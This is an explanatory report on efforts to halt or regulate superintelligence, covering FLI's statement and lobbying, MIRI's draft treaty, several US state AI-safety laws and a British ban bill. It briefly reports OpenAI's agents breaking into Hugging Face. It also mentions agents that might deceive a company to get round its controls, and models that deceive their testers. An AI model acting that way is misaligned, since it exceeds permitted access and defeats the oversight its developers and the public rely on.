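The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that people could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and strong public support.

The statement has only 30 words, which helped FLI recruit people who agree on little else. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the musician will.i.am also signed. FLI had sought out conservatives such as Bannon to reach Trump's supporters. According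 to the Center for AI Safety, the early signatories included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

FLI has published conflicting figures for the number of signatures. On 26 July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI's main website showed 134,015 on 3 August, the latest figure available. If both were right, almost as many people signed in those eight days as in the previous nine months. It seems more likely that FLI had added names from other petitions or was counting differently, though news of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face may have brought in some of the new signatures.

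Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, denied that it called for a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers consider dangerous. His reading makes the statement sound milder than it is. Companies can normally go ahead once they have shown that they meet a safety rule, but under this proposal a company could satisfy the regulator and still have to wait for public support.

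The conditions are also vague. FLI doesn't say what counts as a broad consensus or whether a poll would be enough to show public support. A poll released with the statement found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence shouldn't be developed until it was provably safe and controllable, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. That suggests public support is a long way off. But the poll is a poor guide to what people would think if superintelligence existed and could cure their illnesses.

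### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

In Brussels, FLI argued that the European Union's AI Act should cover general-purpose AI systems. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, mostly regulated AI by its use, so software for screening job applicants would have faced strict rules. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer could have left most of the duties to the companies that built products with it. The final Act does cover general-purpose systems, but it is hard to say how much of this FLI achieved, because ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations and must have made lawmakers much more receptive.

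FLI's American staff include its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman; its chief government affairs officer, Jason Van Beek; and specialists in state politics. Others build links with trade unions and churches. In October 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited FLI to give its views on AI regulation to a group of senators. FLI has also worked with the Federation of American Scientists on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biological weapons and cybersecurity. The federation's *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* advertised a four-hour event on these subjects in May 2026.

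By 2026 FLI was paying far more attention to the present harms that its critics had accused it of neglecting. In March, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. That month FLI also published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which grew out of a January meeting in New Orleans. According to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, the declaration has 34 principles and calls for labels on AI-generated content, criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, and a ban on legal personhood for AI systems. Its endorsers include Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a longstanding critic of the big technology companies.

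The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that, in a poll on the principles, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77% agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. Agreement this broad helps build a coalition, but it is weak evidence of support for any particular law, because someone who opposes every bill in Congress could agree with both principles.

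FLI ran an advertising campaign on the same themes in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, costing up to $8 million. It said it chose these states because people there were already feeling the economic effects of AI. All five were also due to elect a senator in November. Kleinman (2026) responded to the Senate results in *Statement* by saying that "the pro-human movement is winning".

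### Who organised the Pro-Human Assembly?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. The name could be confused with that of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, the alliance that Tomicah Tillemann runs, but both WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) and The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) name FLI as the organiser. FLI calls the event "our 1-day convening" on its home page.

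Nearly 300 people attended the event in a ballroom, including religious leaders, Hollywood actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar both spoke, and Sanders promised that their bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Representative Chip Roy, a Republican, was more worried about unemployment and the dignity of work.

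Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other and disagreed sharply about China. Sanders hoped that President Trump and President Xi would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to stop any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge with China and to remove all Chinese citizens from American laboratories. The two plans are hard to reconcile, because a treaty that both countries could trust would involve each letting the other's inspectors see a lot of sensitive equipment. FLI can put both men on the same platform because it asks them to endorse a principle, but anyone drafting a bill or a treaty would have to choose between their plans.

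Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the event. The company heads who wanted to pace AI development had spoken out only a few days before, so Warren had reasons besides the event to speak up that week.

FLI has been friendlier than ControlAI to the idea of pacing. After world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations later in September, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. By November FLI was criticising a company by name, in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI that can build itself.

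Nobody can be sure in advance which model will turn out to be superintelligent, but a company knows when it hands research over to its models, so a law could target that handover before anyone built a superintelligence. But engineers at AI companies already use models to write much of their code, so legislators would have to decide how much help from AI is too much.

### Why MIRI turned from mathematics to politics

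Yudkowsky and two backers founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he concluded that such a machine would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did a good deal of public outreach in its early years, including the annual conferences where DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel. According to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it sold the conferences after 2012, took its present name and put most of its effort into mathematics. Soares became executive director in 2015 and made the work even more technical.

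One of the problems concerned an AI that designs its own successor. A cautious AI would need proof that it could trust the successor's reasoning. But a theorem in logic prevents any ordinary mathematical system from proving that everything it can prove is true, so the AI couldn't approve even an exact copy of itself this way. MIRI's researchers looked for ways around this and similar obstacles, hoping to understand how a safe AI would reason before other people built a dangerous one.

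Deep learning made this approach look much less promising. Engineers got impressive results by training neural networks on huge datasets without any such theory, and it was unclear how to apply the mathematics to systems whose reasoning nobody could read. In 2018 MIRI began keeping most of its new research private by default, in case the results helped people build more powerful AI. In 2020 Soares told supporters that the research MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

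In 2023, MIRI made Bourgon chief executive and Soares president. Bourgon had worked there since 2012 and handled much of its daily running. MIRI said the change partly recognised how the two men already divided the work. A larger change followed in January 2024, when Bourgon announced that policy and communications would take priority over research. MIRI's leaders had come to think that researchers were very unlikely to solve the problem before companies built superintelligence, and that an international halt was the best hope. The release of ChatGPT had also made politicians and the public much more willing to listen.

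The failure of MIRI's own research is not strong evidence that everyone else's will fail. MIRI's mathematicians mostly did not study the behaviour of actual models. Many researchers at AI companies and universities do, and some of them are considerably more hopeful. MIRI replies that safety problems that look solved in a weak model may return in one capable enough to deceive its testers, and that there may then be no second chance to solve them.

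### What the 2025 book asks governments to do

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for the general public, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence using methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

They ask governments to stop the race everywhere by international agreement. Countries would gather all the computer chips capable of training powerful AI in places that inspectors from several countries could monitor. Since nobody knows how few chips would be dangerous, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a very low limit. For example, it could be illegal to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. Governments would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient ways of building AI.

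Their most controversial proposal is that if a country refuses to cooperate and builds a large data centre, other countries should first explain that they fear for their lives and, if diplomacy fails, be prepared to destroy the data centre, even though this could start a war. The proposal follows if superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone, but it is much harder to defend if the danger is 5%, because a war between nuclear powers could itself kill a large share of humanity.

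### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work on MIRI's governance team, describe in detail what such a halt might involve. They present their proposal as one way to carry out FLI's statement. They share the book's concerns, but their case doesn't depend on its near-certainty about extinction, because they consider even a 10% chance unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of people who had presented work at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

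The agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would form an executive council and could later admit other members. A technical body would coordinate the inspections. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join, because a smaller halt would not last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without restraining anyone else, the next contender might catch up in a couple of years.

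#### Limits on training

The draft would ban training any model using more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The table applies these limits to new models of different sizes, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| New model | Training compute | Under the draft |
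|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| Same compute as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Prohibited |

The upper threshold is a tenth of the compute limit that PauseAI proposes. People could keep using existing models, but companies would have to stop training frontier models many years before any model came close to what most people would call superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and because better methods keep making it possible to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. They expect negotiators to adjust the numbers.

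#### Tracking chips

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing AI chips in much the same ways that PauseAI proposes, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A rough calculation shows what someone could do with a cluster just under the limit. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might use half of that. Sixteen of them would therefore manage 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and need

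10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years, to reach the upper threshold. But they would pass the lower one in about two weeks. So the limit on chips would be quite effective against secret attempts to train a prohibited model, while a small group could easily train one that should have had approval.

#### Inspection and limits on research

Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. They would mainly check whether the chips were running existing models, which would be allowed, or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of this work, so fewer inspectors would have to visit. Inspectors could also demand access to suspicious sites elsewhere. The United States and China would each be free to gather their own evidence, since neither is likely to trust the other, or perhaps the technical body.

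Compute limits alone would gradually stop working as researchers found better training methods. The agreement would therefore prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. Officials would enforce this partly by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. Many scientists would dislike this part of the agreement most. It is probably also the hardest part to police, because a researcher with a good idea needs much less equipment than a company training a frontier model.

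#### Enforcement

Members of the agreement would refuse to sell AI chips, or the machinery for making them, to countries outside it. They could add economic sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they would "disrupt" attempts to develop superintelligence. "Disrupt" could cover anything from sabotage to military force.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the world would lose some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They also admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and propose introducing it in stages. In late 2025 they believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. People disagree about whether governments could verify and keep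 such an agreement.

### What would end the halt, and who would decide

FLI's statement names no court, regulator or international body to decide when its two conditions have been met. The MIRI draft would keep the halt in place until researchers had solved the critical problems of controlling a superintelligence, which could take decades. The executive council would govern the agreement, so the decision to end the halt would rest mainly with the United States and China.

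If most scientists in 2045 believed they could build superintelligence safely, but most people still didn't want it, FLI's prohibition would continue. The MIRI draft has no separate condition about public support, so the two governments could agree to go ahead.

Both governments might also decide that building superintelligence is worth the risk while most scientists still think it too dangerous. FLI's conditions would clearly forbid this, but nobody would be in place to enforce them. The MIRI draft provides for inspectors, but they would answer to the governments that wanted to proceed. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly as the technology changed. They presumably expect that governments that had gone to such lengths to prevent superintelligence would stay afraid of it, but no government can promise that its successors will.

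Negotiators could add FLI's two conditions to an agreement like MIRI's by requiring the council to wait for a scientific panel and some test of public opinion. The Chinese government, which doesn't hold competitive national elections, would then have to accept a public veto over one of its most important strategic decisions.

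## Which groups seek laws against misuse rather than a halt?

Several campaign groups accept that companies will keep building stronger models, and ask legislatures to regulate how they build them. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Secure AI Project mostly take this approach. By the end of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed the kind of laws these groups want.

These laws draw on a small set of duties. A company writes a safety plan that describes which dangers it tests for and how it will respond to them. Its testers might check whether a model can guide a novice through the hard steps of growing a dangerous virus, or break into a practice network by itself. The company publishes a summary of the results and reports serious accidents to the state. Employees can warn officials without losing their jobs. In the strictest version, an outside auditor also checks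 whether the company followed its plan.

Campaigners usually argue for these duties by warning that AI could help people build weapons. Scott Wisor of the nonprofit Secure AI told Illinois senators that three of the leading developers had found in their own safety tests that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*).

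### The groups and the one-sentence statement

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which he and Oliver Zhang founded in San Francisco in 2022. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement. The signatories asked the world to treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", as quoted in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Hundreds of professors signed it, along with the company heads whose names ControlAI shows to lawmakers.

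The statement proposes no law, so people could sign it whether they wanted a ban, a licensing system or more money for research. The centre's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, spent the following year working on a Californian bill that would have let development continue. The centre has also promised to deliver the signatures on the #TeamHuman call for a global slowdown, so it only partly belongs in this section.

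Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, while she was still at school, and was its president in 2025. Encode co-sponsored California's SB 53 (Encode AI, 2025). In California, an outside organisation can "sponsor" a bill by helping a legislator write it and then lobbying for it.

Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who co-leads Public First Action, was president of Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2025. That year the group lobbied against a proposal by Republicans in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The proposal would have blocked every state law described below, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

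The Alliance for Secure AI opposed it too. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist and early Tea Party organiser, founded the Alliance in 2025 and is its chief executive. The group began with a six-figure advertising campaign that had different warnings about AI for liberals and conservatives. In June 2026 it asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go further. The Secure AI Project, another of SB 53's sponsors, is a separate group with a similar name, and is apparently the "Secure AI" for which Wisor testified.

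### California's veto and its second attempt

The Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, a yearly audit.

SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. If a violation caused harm or threatened public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

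Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, so it could leave out a small specialised model that was just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended a policy of "trust but verify".

Wiener wrote SB 53 along those lines, and Newsom signed it a year to the day after the veto. The Governor of California (2025) presented it as a model for the nation, needed because the federal government had failed to act. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has yearly revenue above $500 million. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

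California law requires developers to publish safety plans and reports on new models, and forbids them from punishing employees for whistleblowing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California State Senate, 2025), normally within 15 days.

The sponsors of SB 53 made substantial concessions to advance it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed the definition of some incidents to those that cause harm. Companies' assessments of the models they use internally would no longer be public, although the state would get confidential summaries. Anthropic supported the bill. SB 53 has no audit requirement and no equivalent of SB 1047's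 rule against releasing a dangerous model.

### Auditors that nobody has to hire

Newsom signed two more bills on 9 September 2026, both about the people who check AI systems. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organisation". These organisations may charge the companies they assess, but their fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses.

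The group Fathom sponsored SB 813. An earlier version would have created a commission to write standards for auditors to apply, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law leaves out the commission. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier and creates no fines. McNerney also calls the scheme voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

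A company might still want an assessment as protection in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, having had an audit counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. The second bill, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

### New York's rewritten law

Encode was among the supporters of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York legislators passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum, she complained that it put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

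The new text closely follows California's law and uses the same revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalties were cut by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Negotiators also dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

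The June version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text does not include that rule. This was the second time campaigners had got such a rule through a legislature and lost it to a governor.

New York requires faster reporting than California. A developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

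### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois began with a broader bill from State Representative Daniel Didech, who wanted large AI companies to have a child protection plan for chatbots that minors were likely to use. Anthropic supported him. Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version, then switched to the narrower SB 315 after negotiations revealed what she called "recommendations and red lines". Moore (2026) also reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired lobbyists in the state capital. OpenAI said that similar laws in several states were creating a national approach without federal action.

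The yearly audit caused the most trouble. Senate Republican leader John Curran said he could see nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Schweikert reports that Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency contributed to the amendments that followed. Auditors must now show they are competent. An auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The same amendments delayed the main deadline from 2027 to 2028.

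Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of start-ups, still thought the audits would be expensive for companies with few lawyers or none. That seems unlikely, because the audits would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. He has a better point about companies that adapt someone else's large model. The compute threshold counts the original training as well as later changes, so a small firm could become a frontier developer. But it would have lighter duties than a large developer, need no audit and be exempt from the main fines.

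The Illinois Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5, and The X Radio reports that the House passed it by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require independent audits. In a statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats, the Transparency Coalition, another group that favours disclosure, welcomed the law as the end of "blind trust".

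Illinois requires audits but keeps no list of approved auditors. California is about to designate qualified verifiers, whose use will be voluntary, and a company might well hire one of them for its Illinois audit.

| Law | Status at the end of 2026 | Groups and companies behind it | Whom it covers | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action | Developers of models that take over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
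| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action; Anthropic | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Signed; in force from January 2027 | Fathom | Auditors that apply to become official verifiers | No fines; a verifier can lose its status |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Unconfirmed | AI auditors | Unconfirmed |
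| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Encode | As SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly in force from 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 | Secure AI, Transparency Coalition; Anthropic and OpenAI | As SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |

### A model that could help make a weapon

Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue finishes a frontier model in March 2028, and its tests suggest that the model could give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is SB 315's formal name, it would go through these steps:

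1. It makes sure that the state emergency agency has its current disclosure statement, which lists the company's main owners and contacts, and pays its share of the agency's costs.
2. It compares the test results with the danger thresholds in its published safety plan. The company chooses these thresholds itself.
3. It applies the safeguards described in the plan. It might train the model to refuse certain questions, or check the identity of customers who work with pathogens. It then reviews whether they are adequate as part of its decision to release the model.
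4. By the day of release, it publishes a summary of the risks it assessed, what it found and how far outsiders were involved.
5. If its staff use the model internally, it sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks, normally every three months.
6. Once a year, it pays an auditor to check whether it has complied. It publishes the auditor's report within 30 days, with secrets blacked out.

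The Act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys over $1 billion of property. Help with biological weapons counts, unless much the same information is available outside AI models. The company would have 72 hours to report such an incident.

These steps don't stop the company from releasing the model. It could conclude that its safeguards were weak, publish that conclusion and go ahead, as long as its own plan allowed this. If the plan didn't, the company could change it and would have 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. The auditor checks whether the company follows the Act and its plan, so a company with a lax plan could pass. No official can refuse permission, recall the model or stop the company from training a stronger one.

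Illinois bars a large developer from building or running a frontier model in the state only if the developer fails to file the disclosure statement or pay the fee. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

A company that breaks its own safety plan faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if it has broken the Act before. The company in the example takes in $3 million in under three hours. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws, which the Act leaves in place, may deter it more. Victims can't sue under the Act itself, because only the state's attorney general can enforce these fines.

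The Act also covers hacking narrowly, counting a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human supervision. If a gang directs a model step by step as the model breaks into a bank, the attack generally falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. New York's law uses the same wording, so neither law requires developers to test whether their models can help with human-directed attacks of this kind.

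The Illinois definitions cover loss of control, though imperfectly. Nobody is known to have been injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it wouldn't count. OpenAI's lawyers could have needed much longer than 72 hours to decide whether this incident qualified.

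### Whether writing down a danger prevents it

People who want a halt object that such laws document danger without preventing it. The weapon example largely supports this objection. Under PauseAI's proposed treaty, an agency could refuse to let the company train or release the model, whereas officials in Illinois would only receive a report about it. If a company releases a model that anyone can download, a report published the same day comes too late to do much good.

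They also have reason to worry that legislators will stop there. Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that modest standards might "get locked in as the long-term norm". Politicians who have passed an AI safety law can tell voters they have dealt with the problem.

Supporters of disclosure reply that these laws can pass and be enforced now. They are clearly right that the laws can pass. No legislature has come close to voting 110 to 0 for a ban on superintelligence, and Iwry himself considers SB 315 a sensible choice given what legislators thought was politically achievable. But SB 315 passed easily partly because the companies it covers supported it. New York's legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. For them, the laws mainly make an existing practice mandatory. That changes little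 at first, but it is useful if competition gets fiercer, because the companies can't quietly drop the practice.

"Enforced now" is more doubtful, because only California's SB 53 was in force by the end of 2026. The Illinois rules start in two stages (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), and the audits belong to the second. Wisor told the Illinois senators that the capabilities of AI models double every four months. If he is right, they will double four and a half times in the 18 months between Pritzker's signature and the first audit year, making models about 23 times as capable by whatever measure he was using.

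The federal government may also obstruct state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those they considered too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can lead to years of litigation. Illinois planned for the possibility of a federal law with equivalent reporting and audit rules, which companies could follow instead of the state's.

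The best argument for disclosure may be that a halt would need it too. A government would have to know about a dangerous training run before it could stop it. The reports on internal use give officials some idea of what companies are running before the public sees it, but officials also need employees who are free to tell them when a company is lying. A legislature would still have to give officials the power to order a stop.

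### The Alliance goes to court

On 12 November 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the child safety group Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company in San Francisco. The suit seeks something much closer to a halt than laws against misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes it as an attempt to block the companies from developing AI models. Steinhauser accused them of racing to build systems that they admit they can't reliably control, and of handing AI research over to AI.

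The groups rely heavily on statements by the companies' leaders, including Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. The new state laws could help in later cases of this kind, because every published risk assessment is further evidence of what a company knew before it released a model.

The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets judges order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice. Private plaintiffs must normally show that they lost money or property because of the practice, so the companies will probably challenge the groups' right to sue before either side argues whether AI is dangerous.

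## What would the bills to ban superintelligence or compel a shutdown do?

Two national bills from September 2026, one at Westminster and one in Congress, would let officials stop a training run, which none of the new state laws allows. Both bills would make it a crime to build superintelligence and would also restrict models that fall well short of it. Neither had become law by December 2026. Politicians in the two countries had separately proposed emergency powers to switch AI systems off, but the British government had rejected the idea of a "kill switch".

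### The British definition

Alex Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do to the state. The draft behind it, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". These authorities are the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police.

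ControlAI wrote the May draft with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill that Sobel introduced has an almost identical definition, judging by the quotation in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Other clauses may have changed over the summer.

This definition doesn't measure intelligence. A system that could solve every open problem in mathematics would be legal if it had no means of interfering with the police or the army. A specialised hacking system that could disable military networks might be illegal, even if it were useless at everything else. An obedient system could also be illegal, because the test is what a system can do, not what it has done or is likely to do.

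Sobel presented the bill as a matter of sovereignty. He told MPs that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and borrowed the Brexit slogan "take back control", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that this kind of framing matters more than whether the bill passes, because governments accept higher economic costs for security than for consumer protection. That is plausible, but governments that see AI as a security matter may also want to build it faster than their rivals.

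### Precursors

The draft also restricts what it calls precursors to superintelligence, so officials could act before anyone builds one.

| Precursor | What the draft covers | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, meaning chips and machines built mainly for AI work; ministers could add others | Designated suppliers record who uses how much and why, and report suspected crimes |
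| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, each without meaningful human control | Developers take precautions against improving these skills |
| Accelerants | AI that does a substantial part of AI research with little human direction | A criminal offence |

Under the draft, the Home Secretary would designate computing suppliers, starting with those that provide a large share of the country's AI computing. Their records would show officials which customers were using enough computing power to train a frontier model. The draft contains no compute threshold, and nobody would need permission merely because a model was large.

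The rules on skills would probably affect companies most. The Home Secretary would have to set precautions that reduce the chance of a "material" improvement, meaning one that an expert would consider a meaningful increase in the skill. Developers might have to remove hacking manuals from the training data and avoid rewarding a model for breaking into computers. They would also have to manage abilities that carry over into the four skills, such as programming, because training a model to find and fix bugs also makes it better at finding bugs to exploit.

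Companies want each new frontier model to be better at programming and at carrying out long tasks alone. Depending on how strict the Home Secretary is, the precautions could hold up most of that work in Britain or require little more than some data filtering. The draft asks for rules in proportion to the risk, and the Home Secretary would have to explain the reasoning to Parliament and review it at least every six months. But how strict the law is in practice would depend on regulations that nobody has written.

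The clause on accelerants is easier to apply. Engineers could legally let a model propose changes to the next model's design if they approved the plan before each stage of the work. They would be committing a crime if they let a group of AI agents choose the experiments, run them and use the results to redesign the model, with nobody approving each stage beforehand. Inspectors could check the company's records to see who had approved what, but an engineer who approved hundreds of plans a day without reading them would still satisfy the wording.

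### Crimes, fines and inspectors

The draft would make it an offence to try to develop a superintelligence, or to help someone else do so, whether on purpose or through "reckless disregard" of the risk. Deploying or operating one would also be an offence. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could pay up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The same penalties would apply to automating AI research.

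For a company with a turnover of £100 billion, the maximum fine would be £10 billion. If it carried on, a court could add up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each further day:

0.05 × (£100 billion ÷ 365) ≈ £13.7 million a day.

The maximum fine for breaking a safety plan in Illinois is $3 million. Courts would also have to confiscate the models, data and equipment involved and normally order them destroyed.

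These penalties could apply to people with no interest in superintelligence, because deliberately improving one of the four skills counts as helping to develop it. On a plain reading, a London security firm would be committing a crime that can carry a life sentence if it trained an AI agent to break into banks' networks by itself so that the banks could repair the weaknesses. Its good intentions would be no defence. A life sentence is unlikely, because the judge would have to consider each person's role and any steps taken to limit the risk, but the firm's lawyers would probably tell it to stop.

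A company that improved such a skill by accident would have more protection. The court would presume there had been a substantial risk, but prosecutors would still have to show that the company gave the risk too little thought, or went ahead when a reasonable developer would not have. Failing to take the official precautions would normally be enough to prove recklessness. Ministers would also have to create a scheme for companies to report accidents without fear of prosecution, and another to protect whistleblowers.

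Inspectors could enter business premises and demand to test any AI system. They could forbid the company from watching the tests or keeping the results, presumably so that it couldn't train the model to pass them. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity if they reasonably believed that someone had broken the law, or was likely to, and that continuing the activity might contribute to a superintelligence.

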